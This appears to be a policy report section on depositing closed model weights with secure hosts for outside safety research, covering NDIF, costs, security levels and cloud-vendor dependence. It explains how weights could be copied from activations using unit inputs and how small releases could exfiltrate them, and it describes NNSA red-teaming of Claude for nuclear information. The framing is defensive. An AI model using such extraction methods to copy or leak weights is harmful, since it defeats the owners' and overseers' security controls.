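Most of the study doesn't require the raw recording to leave the host. If the pattern is a single direction in each layer, stored as a list of 16,384 numbers, the result for all 100 layers is 3.3 megabytes, a millionth the size of the original recording. Sending it out under the 32-kilobyte cap would take less than two minutes. A reviewer couldn't usefully read the file but could check its size. Someone smuggling out the weights in files that small would need almost 200,000 releases. A fixed data allowance would therefore protect the model better than inspecting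 each file, provided that it covered all the researchers together. Otherwise, several people could pool their shares.

The fine-tuning in step 3 creates another file to protect. If the researchers adjust all the weights, they produce a second 640-gigabyte model that is about as valuable to a thief as the original. They could instead train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the model while its original weights stay fixed. An adapter is often less than 1 percent of the model's size and is of little use without the model.

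### The National Deep Inference Fabric

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) already lets outside researchers run experiments of this kind without moving the raw activations. Northeastern University leads the project, the National Science Foundation funds it, and its main computer is DeltaAI at the University of Illinois. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes the service and NNsight, the software researchers use to send experiments to it.

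NNsight extends PyTorch, a widely used programming library for neural networks. A researcher writes nearly ordinary PyTorch code on a laptop. NNsight turns it into an "intervention graph", a list of operations that specifies which values to read from the model, what to compute from them and which values to put back. It sends this graph as a text file to NDIF, where the model is already in memory. The server carries out these operations as the model runs and returns only the values the researcher marked for saving.

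In one example from the paper, a few lines of code set three neurons in a middle layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to a high value. The model then completes "The truth is the" with "lie" instead of "truth". The second step of the example study would look much the same, with the researcher's pattern in place of the three neurons.

Many researchers can share one copy of the model because each graph applies only to its own run and leaves the original unchanged. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrast this with Garçon, an internal Anthropic system that lets researchers attach any code to a model. That code could interfere with other people's experiments, so each Garçon user needs a separate copy of the model in memory.

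Shared, preloaded models also save time. On an ordinary research cluster, a job has to load the weights before it can start, and the wait grows almost in proportion to the model's size. In the developers' tests, experiments on models with three billion or more parameters finished sooner when sent to NDIF than when run on a private machine. Another system, Petals, sends activations to the researcher's computer for editing and then back. NDIF was about as fast as Petals at running a model unchanged, but much faster when the experiment changed the activations. Running experiments where the weights are stored is therefore worthwhile even when theft isn't a concern.

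The paper's survey of 184 interpretability papers also found that 60.6 percent of those published since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing earns 25 percent. Much better open-weight models were available, and the paper suggests that the engineering needed to run them held researchers back. The survey dates from 2024 and the field has moved on, but deposited weights would probably still get little use if a host supplied only machines and no team of engineers.

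#### Changes for closed models

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that NDIF gives no access to closed models, but they consider it technically feasible for companies to adopt the design while keeping their weights secret. The code is free, so a laboratory or cloud customer could install its own version. Some features would carry over well. Model providers already decide who may use their models on NDIF, and a reviewer can more easily inspect an experiment written as a list of known operations than one written as an arbitrary program.

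Other parts would need redesigning, since NDIF hosts models whose weights are already public and has no reason to hide them. NNsight users download a description of the model's structure before they start, and many developers treat that structure as a trade secret. A developer could supply a simplified version with generic names for the model's components, but researchers would lose some information they might need.

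Blocking requests to save the weights wouldn't prevent copying, because a researcher can recover weights from activations. Much of a model consists of layers that multiply a list of numbers, *x*, by a table of weights, *W*, to produce *Wx*. If a researcher sets the first number in *x* to one and all the others to zero, the output is the first column of *W*. If *x* has 16,384 numbers, repeating this for each position copies the whole table. Setting a layer's input and saving its output are both ordinary parts of interpretability research.

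Charnock and colleagues' warning that testers might reconstruct parts of a model is therefore well founded for any service that allows free editing. The host could forbid unnatural inputs like these, but a determined thief could disguise them, and legitimate experiments sometimes use strange inputs too. A data allowance is more reliable, because one table of this size takes up 537 megabytes, more than 160 results from the example study would take up, and the model contains the equivalent of about 1,200 such tables.

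The host would also need to monitor its own staff. NDIF's administrators can presumably copy any model it runs, which is harmless when the models are public. A host for closed weights would need the insider protections in RAND's SL3, perhaps with confidential computing to hide the weights from the machine's operators.

### The same study at five hosts

With a service like NDIF in place, the five kinds of host would differ mainly in their rules and working routines. No one has measured these differences for a deposit, so the times in the table are rough estimates.

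| Host | Who could take part | Adding new software | Repeating an experiment | Publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP High region | People approved by the customer and developer | Hours to days | Minutes to hours | On the developer's terms, plus any from a sponsoring agency |
| Classified region | Cleared people working for a federal customer | Days to weeks | Minutes to hours with existing tools | After government review |
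| Classified laboratory machine | Cleared people with a need to know | Days to weeks | Hours, in competition with weapons work | After government review |
| Open-science laboratory machine | US and foreign scientists with an approved project | Hours | Hours to days, depending on the queue | Normally expected, on the developer's terms |
| University center | People approved by the university and developer | Hours | Minutes to hours | Normally expected, on the developer's terms |

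Researchers couldn't run the study on the services that agencies now use to access closed models. Amazon Bedrock, which sells access to models in AWS's government regions, takes prompts and returns answers. AWS (2026) advertises that the newer system behind some of Bedrock's models has "zero operator access", meaning that even AWS's own operators are supposed to be locked out. This is good for security, but researchers would need the weights on separate rented machines with tools for reading activations. In a FedRAMP High region, those machines could probably support the whole study if the customer's security official accepted the software.

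An open-science machine has plenty of computing power for the recording and fine-tuning, but its job queue doesn't suit a service that people use all day. The laboratory would have to reserve some processors permanently for the model, as NDIF's arrangement with DeltaAI does. A university center could do the same on a smaller scale, and of the five hosts it would be the easiest for students and visiting researchers to use. Developers would be least likely to permit the study at these two hosts, even though it would be most convenient there, because they have the weakest security.

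On classified systems, delays add up because interpretability research takes so much trial and error. A study that needs 50 rounds of changes could take a couple of weeks if each round takes an hour, but almost two years if each round brings in new code that takes two weeks to clear. Researchers could avoid much of this delay by developing their method on an open-weight model outside the classified system and bringing in a finished version. NNsight makes this easier because it stores an experiment separately from the model, although a method that works on Llama might need considerable changes for another model.

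The fine-tuning step would suit a classified laboratory machine built for training, such as the planned Sandstone part of Mission at Los Alamos, but the researchers would have trouble showing the modified model to anyone else.

The classified hosts do worst on publishing. People who work on classified systems normally have to submit papers about that work for review before publication, and reviewers could remove details that other scientists need. Open laboratories can have restrictions too. Berkeley Lab's *Confidential Sensitive and Proprietary Info* mentions results that researchers may not publish without approval from a sponsor or the Energy Department. At any host, a developer would probably ask to check papers for its trade secrets. A fair contract would limit this review to trade secrets and set a deadline, so that the developer couldn't suppress an embarrassing result.

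Other groups also need to be able to check the finding, so the host's fixed copy would help only if competing research groups could use it. At a classified host, only people with clearances could repeat the experiment, and most of the field would have to trust their results.

### The nuclear agency's tests of Claude

Government staff have already safety-tested a closed model in a Top Secret cloud. Beginning in April 2024, specialists at the NNSA tried to get Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to reveal information that could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reports that Anthropic arranged the work through AWS and that the agency later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The pilot was due to run until February 2025.

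A classified setting made sense for this project because only people who know nuclear secrets can judge whether a model's answer comes dangerously close to one, and they can't type those secrets into a commercial chatbot. Anthropic didn't disclose what the testers found. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the testers examined Claude's activations or retrained it, so the project is evidence only about testing with prompts.

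After a year of tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could receive. Anthropic used it to build a classifier that flags suspicious conversations, then tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial prompts based on examples from the NNSA. The agency checked whether the results matched the correct labels, and the two sides repeated the process to improve the classifier. This process didn't require the NNSA to reveal its secrets or Anthropic to hand over its users' conversations.

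The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the dangerous prompts, raised no false alarms and was right 96.2 percent of the time overall. All its errors were missed dangerous prompts, so about 73 percent of the test prompts were dangerous (3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 0.73). If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier with a true false-alarm rate of 3 percent could judge 80 harmless prompts without an error. That rate would matter in real use, where almost all conversations are harmless.

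Anthropic saw false alarms after it began using the classifier on some of Claude's traffic. The classifier flagged conversations about nuclear weapons in Middle East news, but a later step that reviews several flagged conversations together classified them as harmless. It also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. The project therefore produced a working safeguard, and Anthropic planned to share its approach with other developers.

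This kind of test suits questions where the tester holds secret knowledge, prompting the model is enough and the useful result fits in a short list. Chemical and biological weapons are obvious candidates, and the US government's AI testing center has agreements with developers that cover national security risks. Outside scientists can't see the prompts, Claude's answers or the NNSA's standard for a dangerous answer, so they can't check the result or apply the method to another model. They also learn nothing about why Claude gave a particular answer, which is the main thing a deposit is supposed to let them study.

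### Delay before new models arrive

Researchers may learn little about the newest model by studying an old one, so a host also needs to receive models reasonably soon after release. The dates when models reached government hosts give some idea of the technical and administrative delay.

| Model | Host | Public release | Arrival | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Microsoft's Top Secret cloud | March 2023 | By May 2024 | Up to 14 months |
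| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AWS's Top Secret cloud | June 2024 | January 2025 | 7 months |
| o3 | Los Alamos | April 2025 | May 2025; in use by late August | 1 to 4 months |
| GPT OSS | AWS GovCloud | August 2025 | April 2026 | Almost 9 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AWS GovCloud | September 2025 | November 2025 | About 6 weeks |
| GPT-5.2 | Microsoft's Secret and Top Secret clouds | December 2025 | January 2026 | About 5 weeks |

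The wait for closed models has become much shorter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached AWS's Top Secret cloud about seven months after its release (AWS News Feed, *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, 2025), whereas GPT-5.2 reached Microsoft's classified clouds in about five weeks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 launched commercially on Bedrock in September (AWSInsider, *AWS Expands Reach of Latest Claude Sonnet 'Most Intelligent' AI Model*, 2025), and AWS added it to the unclassified GovCloud on November 10 (AWS, 2025). The table covers only six models, and vendors publicize their successes, so the typical delay could be longer.

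Of the recent models, GPT OSS, OpenAI's open-weight family, took the longest to reach agencies through AWS, as AWS's *OpenAI GPT OSS and NVIDIA Nemotron Models Available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) shows. Anyone could have downloaded the weights on the day of their release, so secrecy can't explain the delay. AWS may have had engineering work to finish or seen little demand from agencies. A research host that wanted a particular model could get it running sooner by installing the weights itself.

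Agencies can't always use a model for sensitive work as soon as it becomes available in a region. AWS (2026) added GPT-5.4 to GovCloud on June 3, 2026, and announced the model's FedRAMP High and IL4/5 approvals in the second half of that month. AWS apparently seeks approval for some models by name, unlike OpenAI with GPT-5.6.

A delay of a few months would do little harm to a study of how a model represents false statements, and some researchers would prefer an older model that other groups have already examined. The same delay would be a serious problem for testing before release. All six models in the table reached their government hosts after the public could use or download them, and the NNSA started work on Claude 3 Sonnet about a month after its launch. A host meant to find dangerous flaws before release would need the weights while the developer was still changing them, and each new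 version would have to go through the same transfer and checks.

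## What each host costs

A service like NDIF keeps a model in memory so that researchers can start an experiment at any time. The host pays for the hardware whether or not anyone is using it, and it also needs security and staff. A rough formula for the yearly cost is:

yearly cost = (accelerators × hours × price per hour) + (one-off security costs ÷ years of use) + staff + review of what leaves

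The researcher may pay all, some or none of this total cost. Computing time at a national laboratory is usually free to a visiting scientist because taxpayers have already bought the machine. Comparing only what researchers pay would make the laboratory look much cheaper than it is.

### Renting accelerators for a trillion-parameter model

At two bytes per parameter, a model with one trillion parameters takes up two terabytes. NVIDIA's H200 accelerator has 141 gigabytes of memory, and cloud vendors usually rent it in servers of eight. Two servers have 2,256 gigabytes, enough for the weights and some working data. Running all 16 accelerators for a year (8,760 hours) uses 140,160 accelerator-hours.

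AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, a price list for accelerators reserved in advance, includes H200s in commercial regions but not in GovCloud. The closest option in GovCloud is the newer B200, which AWS (2026) added in May. Eight B200s have 1,440 gigabytes of memory, which is too little for the model. Twelve would be enough, but B200s also come in servers of eight, so the host would still rent 16.

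The other prices below date from June 2026 or later. Some come from three price trackers, RunsOn's *p5en EC2 instance family*, CloudPrice's *Standard_ND96isr_H200_v5* and gpu-cost's *NVIDIA H200 rental price per hour* (2026). The rest come from two providers' own pages, Lambda's *AI cloud pricing* and the University of Washington's *Scheduling & Monitoring Jobs*.

| Offer | Accelerator | Price per accelerator-hour | 16 accelerators for a year |
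|---|---|---|---|
| University of Washington, for its own researchers | H200 | $0.90 | $126,000 |
| Cheapest commercial provider | H200 | $3.44 | $482,000 |
| AWS commercial, reserved | H200 | $6.87 | $962,000 |
| AWS commercial, on demand | H200 | $7.91 | $1.11 million |
| Microsoft Azure commercial, on demand | H200 | $14.75 | $2.07 million |
| Lambda, reserved | B200 | $9.86 | $1.38 million |
| AWS commercial, reserved | B200 | $12.36 | $1.73 million |
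| AWS GovCloud, reserved | B200 | $12.87 | $1.80 million |
| Secret and Top Secret regions | H200 and others | Not public | Unknown |

The choice of vendor affects price much more than the choice between a commercial and a government region. Azure's list price for an H200 is more than four times the cheapest provider's, while AWS charges only about 4 percent more for a reserved B200 in GovCloud than in its US commercial regions. The GovCloud premium can be larger for accelerators rented on demand. In March 2026, ec2db's *p5.48xlarge* listed a server with eight older H100s at $74.50 an hour in GovCloud, 23 percent more than the $60.54 in Virginia.

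Prices for classified clouds are harder to estimate. Microsoft's *Unlocking New Possibilities* (2025) announced H200s in its Secret and Top Secret clouds and told customers to contact their account team. AWS's public price list doesn't cover its classified regions either. Vendors have to recover the cost of separate buildings and cleared staff from a small number of customers, so the premium is probably well above 4 percent.

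Any of these prices could change a lot over a deposit of several years. AWS charged $31.46 an hour for a reserved server with eight H100s in Ohio in March 2025 and $41.53 by the summer of 2026, about a third more. On-demand prices fell for a time. AWS cut the H200 price by 25 percent in June 2025, according to *Announcing up to 45% price reduction for Amazon EC2 NVIDIA GPU-accelerated instances* (2025).

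The host could roughly halve the hardware bill by compressing the weights to one byte per parameter, because the model would then fit on a single server. This would be fine for many experiments, but compression slightly changes the model's internal values, so a group studying those values might insist on the version the developer sells.

### The extra hardware for retraining

Fine-tuning all the weights takes much more memory than running the model. In a common setup, each parameter needs two bytes for the weight and two for its gradient. The training software also keeps a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages of past gradients, at four bytes each. That makes 16 bytes per parameter, or 16 terabytes for the whole model.

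Holding 16 terabytes takes at least 114 H200s, and in practice the host would rent 15 servers with a total of 120. At AWS's reserved commercial price, those servers would cost about $138,000 a week. In GovCloud, 12 B200 servers would have enough memory and cost about $208,000 a week. These are minimum figures because long training texts need additional memory.

Most groups could avoid this expense by training an adapter. An adapter with ten billion parameters, 1 percent of the model's size, needs about 160 gigabytes at 16 bytes per parameter. That would fit beside the weights on the original 16 H200s, with little room for anything else.

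A host doesn't need to own enough hardware for full fine-tuning. A research group might do it for only two or three weeks a year, and a cloud region can rent out the extra servers for just that time. Buying 15 servers would leave most of them idle the rest of the year.

### Authorizations and secure rooms

A host that rents machines in a FedRAMP High region doesn't pay separately for the region's authorization, because the vendor includes that cost in its prices. The host needs its own FedRAMP authorization only if it wants to sell a cloud service to federal agencies. An agency that sponsors the deposit also has to review and authorize the host's system.

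GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) has the best official figures. Eight cloud providers estimated that pursuing FedRAMP authorizations between 2020 and 2022 had cost them between $300,000 and $3.7 million each, though they didn't all count the same things. One provider's estimate of $367,000 covered only the outside assessor, while a small business's $3 million also included its own labor, contractors and changes to its infrastructure. Most agency estimates of the cost of sponsoring a service were between $69,000 and $400,000.

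GAO didn't separate costs for the High level from those for the others. An unofficial website, uinat's *FedRAMP Rev5 cloud authorization*, gives $2 million to $5 million for High, plus $500,000 to $1 million a year for continuous monitoring. This is weak evidence, but it is roughly consistent with the upper part of GAO's range.

If the website's estimates are about right, a new authorization could cost more than the accelerators. At the middle of each range, $3.5 million spread over three years plus $750,000 a year for monitoring comes to $1.9 million a year, or $1.3 million a year if the $3.5 million is spread over six years. A small research host should therefore work inside a vendor's existing authorization if it can.

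Classified work also needs a secure room. For the most sensitive intelligence material, the room must be a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), which is built to resist eavesdropping and electronic surveillance. *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026), from the accounting and consulting firm Plante Moran, puts large SCIFs at around $500 per square foot and says that small or complex ones often exceed $1,000. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* gives a range of $350 to $1,000 per square foot.

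A 1,000-square-foot room at $1,000 per square foot would cost $1 million, or $100,000 a year if the host used it for ten years. If the project ended after three years and nobody else wanted the room, it would cost $333,000 a year. Secret work can often use a simpler room, and many laboratories and defense contractors already have secure space that could also house the weights.

Until recently, a contractor with its own classified project usually had to build a computer system for it. On June 30, 2026, AWS launched Secret Cloud for Industry, which rents Secret-level computing to cleared contractors. According to Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (2026), the service is meant to cut the time it takes to set up a classified system from months to days. Intelligence Community News' *AWS launches Secret Cloud for Industry* reports that research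 institutions can use it if they belong to the National Industrial Security Program, the government's system for clearing private organizations.

This service could save a cleared university or laboratory contractor the cost of a classified server room. It would help an ordinary research group much less, because the group would need a government agency or cleared contractor to sponsor it before it could join the program, and its staff would still need clearances and an approved place to work.

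### Staff, review and the full yearly bill

There are no published staffing figures for a research deposit, so this part of the estimate is guesswork. Suppose the host employs two engineers to maintain the model and the research software, and one security specialist. At $250,000 each, including benefits and overhead, they would cost $750,000 a year.

Someone also has to review the results that leave the system. If researchers request 20 releases a week and each takes an hour to check, the review takes 1,000 hours over 50 weeks and adds $75,000 at $75 an hour. The cost would rise quickly if researchers wanted to export large sets of activations that reviewers had to check by rerunning the experiment.

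A reasonable placeholder for the security term is $400,000, or about $133,000 a year over three years. The $400,000 is the top of the usual range that agencies gave GAO for sponsoring a service. Authorizing one research system in an approved region may take less work.

| Yearly cost in GovCloud | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 16 reserved B200s, all year | $1,804,000 |
| Security review, spread over three years | $133,000 |
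| Three staff | $750,000 |
| Review of results | $75,000 |
| Total | $2,762,000 |

If 30 researchers shared the model, the total would be about $92,000 each. One loaded copy costs the same for one user as for 30, at least until users have to wait for each other. If each researcher needed a private copy, as users of Anthropic's Garçon system did, the accelerators alone would cost $1.8 million per person.

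### Free and subsidized time at laboratories and universities

The University of Washington's $0.90 rate is less than a seventh of AWS's price for the same accelerator. Part of the gap is AWS's profit, and another part is probably a subsidy, since $0.90 seems too low to cover the purchase, electricity, building and staff. If an eight-H200 server cost $400,000 and ran continuously for four years, the purchase alone would come to about $1.43 per accelerator-hour.

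The low price comes with rules that don't suit a deposit. A normal job on the university's cluster, Tillicum, can use up to 16 H200s for up to 24 hours. Users can request permission to run jobs for up to seven days, but each permission expires within six months. A permanently loaded model would need an exception, or at least 52 restarts a year with a possible wait in the queue each time.

Full fine-tuning would not fit under the current rules because the model needs at least 114 accelerators. University of Washington's *Tillicum System Architecture* lists 24 servers, which makes 192 accelerators, but the university's larger and longer jobs together can use no more than 96.

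The University of Washington's *Get Started* also limits the cluster, and therefore the rate, to the university's faculty, academic staff and research units, plus affiliates whom a department sponsors. Students can apply for $250 in credits, enough to run the trillion-parameter model for about 17 hours.

Other universities make similar trade-offs. The University of Wisconsin-Madison tells its researchers that university clusters are generally free or subsidized, but may have queues at busy times and often limit jobs to 24 to 72 hours.

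The price of a national laboratory's machine gives a rough idea of its cost to the public. Frontier at Oak Ridge reportedly cost about $600 million and has around 37,600 accelerators, or roughly $16,000 per accelerator. Over five years of continuous use, that comes to 36 cents per accelerator-hour before electricity, buildings and staff. Frontier's accelerators are older and slower than H200s, and the government bought them in bulk, so this is a lower bound that a small host could not expect to match.

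A laboratory that reserved 16 accelerators for a deposit would also take them away from other scientists. When a machine has more good proposals than time, the main loss is the research it can't do. This loss doesn't appear on any bill, but it is a good reason for a laboratory to refuse a permanent reservation that sits idle at night.

### How the cheapest host changes with use

Renting machines is attractive when researchers use a model only occasionally, because the host can return them between projects, while buying is attractive for year-round use. The table below compares yearly costs for 16 accelerators, excluding the three staff and the review of results, which would cost about the same everywhere.

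The dedicated campus cluster in the table consists of two H200 servers at an assumed $400,000 each, with the cost spread over four years. Power and space add $50,000 a year, and extra security staff and monitoring add $500,000. The classified option uses GovCloud prices because the actual classified prices aren't public, and adds $100,000 a year for a secure room and $200,000 for a security officer.

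| Host | 4 weeks of use | 12 weeks | All year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared university cluster, existing security | $10,000 | $29,000 | $126,000 |
| GovCloud | $272,000 | $548,000 | $1.94 million |
| Dedicated campus cluster, stronger security | $750,000 | $750,000 | $750,000 |
| Classified region, at GovCloud prices | $572,000 | $848,000 | $2.24 million |

The shared university cluster is cheapest at every level of use, but it would probably stop attackers no stronger than a capable professional working alone (SL2), so a developer is unlikely to accept it for a current frontier model. Of the more secure options, GovCloud is cheaper than the campus cluster up to about 18 weeks of use a year. Beyond that the campus cluster is cheaper, and for a full year of use it costs less than half as much.

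This result depends mainly on the security budget. If the campus could reach the same standard for $100,000 a year instead of $500,000, its cluster would become cheaper after about six weeks. If security cost the campus more than about $1.7 million a year, GovCloud would be cheaper even for continuous use. A university that has to hire a team to watch its network day and night could easily spend that much, whereas AWS spreads the same expense over thousands of customers.

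AWS bills for every reserved hour, so a host wouldn't save anything by switching off a reserved server each evening. The host would do better to schedule experiments in intensive blocks of a few weeks. This would suit a planned study but frustrate researchers who want to test a new idea the day they have it.

A larger model would raise every estimate. Developers don't publish the sizes of their closed models, and a model with three trillion parameters would need about three times the memory. The staff and the secure room would cost about the same, so hardware would make up more of the total and the case for buying it would get stronger.

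### Who is paying for new government capacity

Private companies are financing much of the new capacity. In late 2025, Amazon announced it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for US government customers. It planned to start construction in 2026 and add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of computing capacity across GovCloud and its Secret and Top Secret regions. Amazon presumably expects to earn the money back from the agencies that rent the machines, so taxpayers will eventually pay for much of it.

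Under a second plan, AWS and NVIDIA intend to install 100,000 accelerators for classified government work at Impact Level 6 and above, according to Amazon. Edwards (2026), in *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories*, reports that this is part of a wider expansion that will add two million NVIDIA accelerators to AWS's data centers worldwide in 2027 and 2028. The second plan may overlap with the $50 billion one, so adding the 100,000 accelerators to whatever the $50 billion buys could count some of them twice.

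A deposit running on two H200 servers would draw about 20 kilowatts at full load, less than 0.002 percent of the 1.3 gigawatts. Once the new regions are running, a shortage of accelerators is unlikely to prevent a classified deposit. But none of these plans reserves capacity for outside safety researchers, who would still need someone to pay for their computing.

Cloud credits could cover part of the cost. Amazon is offering up to $20 million to help contractors, federally funded research centers and other firms move classified work into its Secret cloud service. At GovCloud prices, $20 million would rent 16 B200s for about 11 years. A larger program, worth up to $1 billion according to Amazon, is for intelligence agencies. In February 2026, AWS also offered up to $100 million for projects at the defense and energy departments. A national laboratory might be able to use one of these programs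 for a deposit of model weights, but a university group would probably need a federal partner. When the credits ran out, the host would have to pay the normal price or move the model.

The Energy Department is also expanding its own machines. It is working with NVIDIA and Oracle on Solstice, a supercomputer with 100,000 accelerators at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. A smaller system there, Equinox, will have 10,000. The department describes the project as a public-private partnership with industry investment, so taxpayers may be paying for only part of it. Reserving 16 accelerators on Equinox would take up less than 0.2 percent of the machine, but Argonne would still have to pay for the staff and stronger security that a deposit requires.

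## Dependence on cloud vendors and model developers

A host that rents accelerators from AWS needs AWS to keep renting them at an affordable price. Dependence here means the loss a host and its researchers would suffer if another party withdrew, raised its price or changed its terms. The dependence is severe if a withdrawal would stop research for a year, and slight if the host could find a replacement within a week.

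Technical dependence comes from the chips and the software that runs a model on them. Operational dependence comes from relying on someone else's staff for repairs and security updates. Financial dependence comes from ownership and contracts, including deals between the vendor and the developer in which the host has no part. A laboratory that owns its supercomputer pays no rent but still depends on a supplier for its chips.

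### Stakes and contracts between vendors and developers

The big cloud vendors own parts of the companies whose weights they would hold. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the two vendors' stakes at Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists Anthropic's minimum spending with each vendor. *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion* (Lee, 2026) reports Amazon's stake in OpenAI, and Amazon itself is the source for the size of OpenAI's contract with it. *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026), from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, gives the figure for OpenAI's purchases from Microsoft.

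| Developer | Vendor | Vendor's stake | Computing contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon | 14.6% | At least $110.0 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Anthropic | Google | 13.4% | At least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | An investor | At least $44.9 billion, November 2026 to June 2033 |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | A "major shareholder" | $250 billion of Azure services |
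| OpenAI | Amazon | About 5% | $38 billion, plus $100 billion over eight years |

Google also develops Gemini, so a copy of Gemini in Google's own cloud would not be a deposit with an outside host at all.

Amazon and Google can't use their shares to tell Anthropic what to do with its weights, because the shares carry no votes. Under the structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company organized by the co-founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial interest in Anthropic chooses most of the board. The vendors' influence comes from their contracts, under which Anthropic owes minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic can't cancel the Amazon contract unless Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it.

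The vendors also depend on the developers, so neither side could easily break with the other. OpenAI supplied $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter that ended in September 2026, about 11 percent of the total, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). About 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who bought Claude through a cloud vendor's marketplace.

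A research host has far less leverage with Amazon than Anthropic does. Renting 16 B200s in GovCloud costs about $1.8 million a year, while Anthropic's minimum spending commitment to Amazon averages $11 billion a year, so the host's business would hardly matter if Amazon had to choose between them.

A vendor's stake in a developer could also give it a reason to dislike certain research. Amazon's shares in Anthropic were worth about $161 billion at the listing price. A published finding that lowered Anthropic's value by 1 percent would cost Amazon $1.6 billion on paper, almost 900 times the yearly rent from the deposit. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, which gives Google a further interest in Anthropic's sales. No vendor is publicly known to have interfered with safety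 research for such reasons, and a large shareholder also benefits when researchers find a flaw before it causes an accident. A host should still want a contract that stops both the vendor and the developer from ending the deposit because of a result.

### Rival models in Amazon's government region

Amazon sells its own Nova models in GovCloud through Bedrock, the same service that offers Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and xAI's Grok. It runs its competitors' models on machines it designed and operates. A vendor in this position could copy a rival's weights, learn from how people use that model, or give its own models the best hardware.

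AWS advertises zero operator access for Bedrock. This applies to both AWS staff and the model's developer, but only "during inference", meaning while the model is answering prompts. The promise doesn't cover uploading, storing or backing up the weights, loading them into memory, or the separate machines that researchers would have to rent.

On those machines, a developer could use attestation, which is cryptographic evidence of what software a computer is running. It would work roughly like this:

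1. The developer encrypts the weights and approves a particular version of the serving software.
2. When the server starts, an AWS component called NitroTPM records a hash of the software that loads and signs the record.
3. A key service compares the record with the approved version and releases the decryption key only if they match.

If an AWS employee added a program that copied the weights, the software's hash would change and the weights would stay encrypted. Researchers change their code constantly, which would normally change the hash too. A service like NDIF avoids this because it receives each experiment as a list of operations, while its own software stays the same.

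AWS makes NitroTPM and the hardware beneath it, so even if a developer ran the key service elsewhere, it would still rely on AWS's equipment for accurate attestations about AWS's own systems. Attestation therefore protects well against a dishonest AWS employee but much less well against a decision by AWS itself.

To deal with that second risk, the contract should forbid the vendor to open, copy or study the weights, keep the staff who build the vendor's own models away from the system, and let an outside auditor inspect the logs. Outsiders can't tell whether current contracts do this. Anthropic published some of its supplier agreements when it filed to go public, but most of those with cloud vendors concern financing, and Rijo found large parts of the commercial terms blacked out.

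Amazon also has a strong commercial reason not to copy Claude's weights. Doing so would probably count as a serious breach, which could release Anthropic from its $110 billion commitment, and OpenAI would have reason to reconsider its own $138 billion commitment. Amazon would be risking these commitments for a model it already profits from as a reseller and shareholder. This deters Amazon only if someone would notice the copying, which is why the logs and the auditor matter.

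Cloud vendors' subtler advantages are harder to prevent. Anthropic warns investors that its cloud suppliers can see its prices and sales terms on their platforms, may learn about its operations, and may put their own computing needs first. In a deposit, the vendor would see how many accelerators the researchers used and when, which reveals much less than sales data. A shortage of accelerators would be a bigger problem, so the host should reserve its servers well in advance.

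Microsoft's position with OpenAI is different because it already has a license to OpenAI's models and products, which lasts through 2032 under an agreement the companies amended in April 2026. Microsoft also released seven models of its own in June, according to 陆. Technical barriers against Microsoft would protect less here, since OpenAI has already agreed to share much of what they would hide. The public summary doesn't cover whether the license would let Microsoft allow outside researchers to study the weights.

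If a cloud vendor already serves a model from its own data centers, depositing the weights with that vendor for research adds little risk that the vendor will copy them, because it has been able to do so since it began selling the model. A developer would take on much more risk by sending the weights to a vendor that has never held them.

### Chip makers and developers as suppliers to research centers

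A laboratory or university that owns its computer can keep a model running without a cloud vendor's permission, but it depends on the companies that made the computer and its chips, and on the model's developer.

The weights are no use without software that divides the model among many accelerators, manages their memory and handles requests from several users at once. Developers usually write much of this software themselves and keep it secret. A research center would need a copy, instructions for running it, and technical support when it fails. The software might also need changes before researchers could read activations, because a system built to return text quickly may not save them.

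A cloud vendor was involved even at Los Alamos, which runs o3 on its own supercomputer, Venado. OpenAI planned to work with Microsoft on the installation, and Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* also describes it as a joint deployment. Venado is not part of Microsoft's cloud, and neither company has publicly explained why Microsoft was involved. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology was still exclusive in January 2025, which may have given it a say in where the models ran. It may also have supplied serving software or engineers. It is also not publicly known who now fixes software faults, since most of the two companies' engineers can't enter the network.

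Losing a developer's support would harm a host more slowly than losing a cloud account. If AWS closed a host's account, the experiments would stop that day. If OpenAI stopped helping Los Alamos, o3 would probably keep running unless it depended on a license or key that expires. Safety researchers often want an unchanged model, so they could do without newer versions. Problems would arise when someone found a security flaw in the serving software, or when the laboratory replaced Venado and nobody could adapt the software to the next machine.

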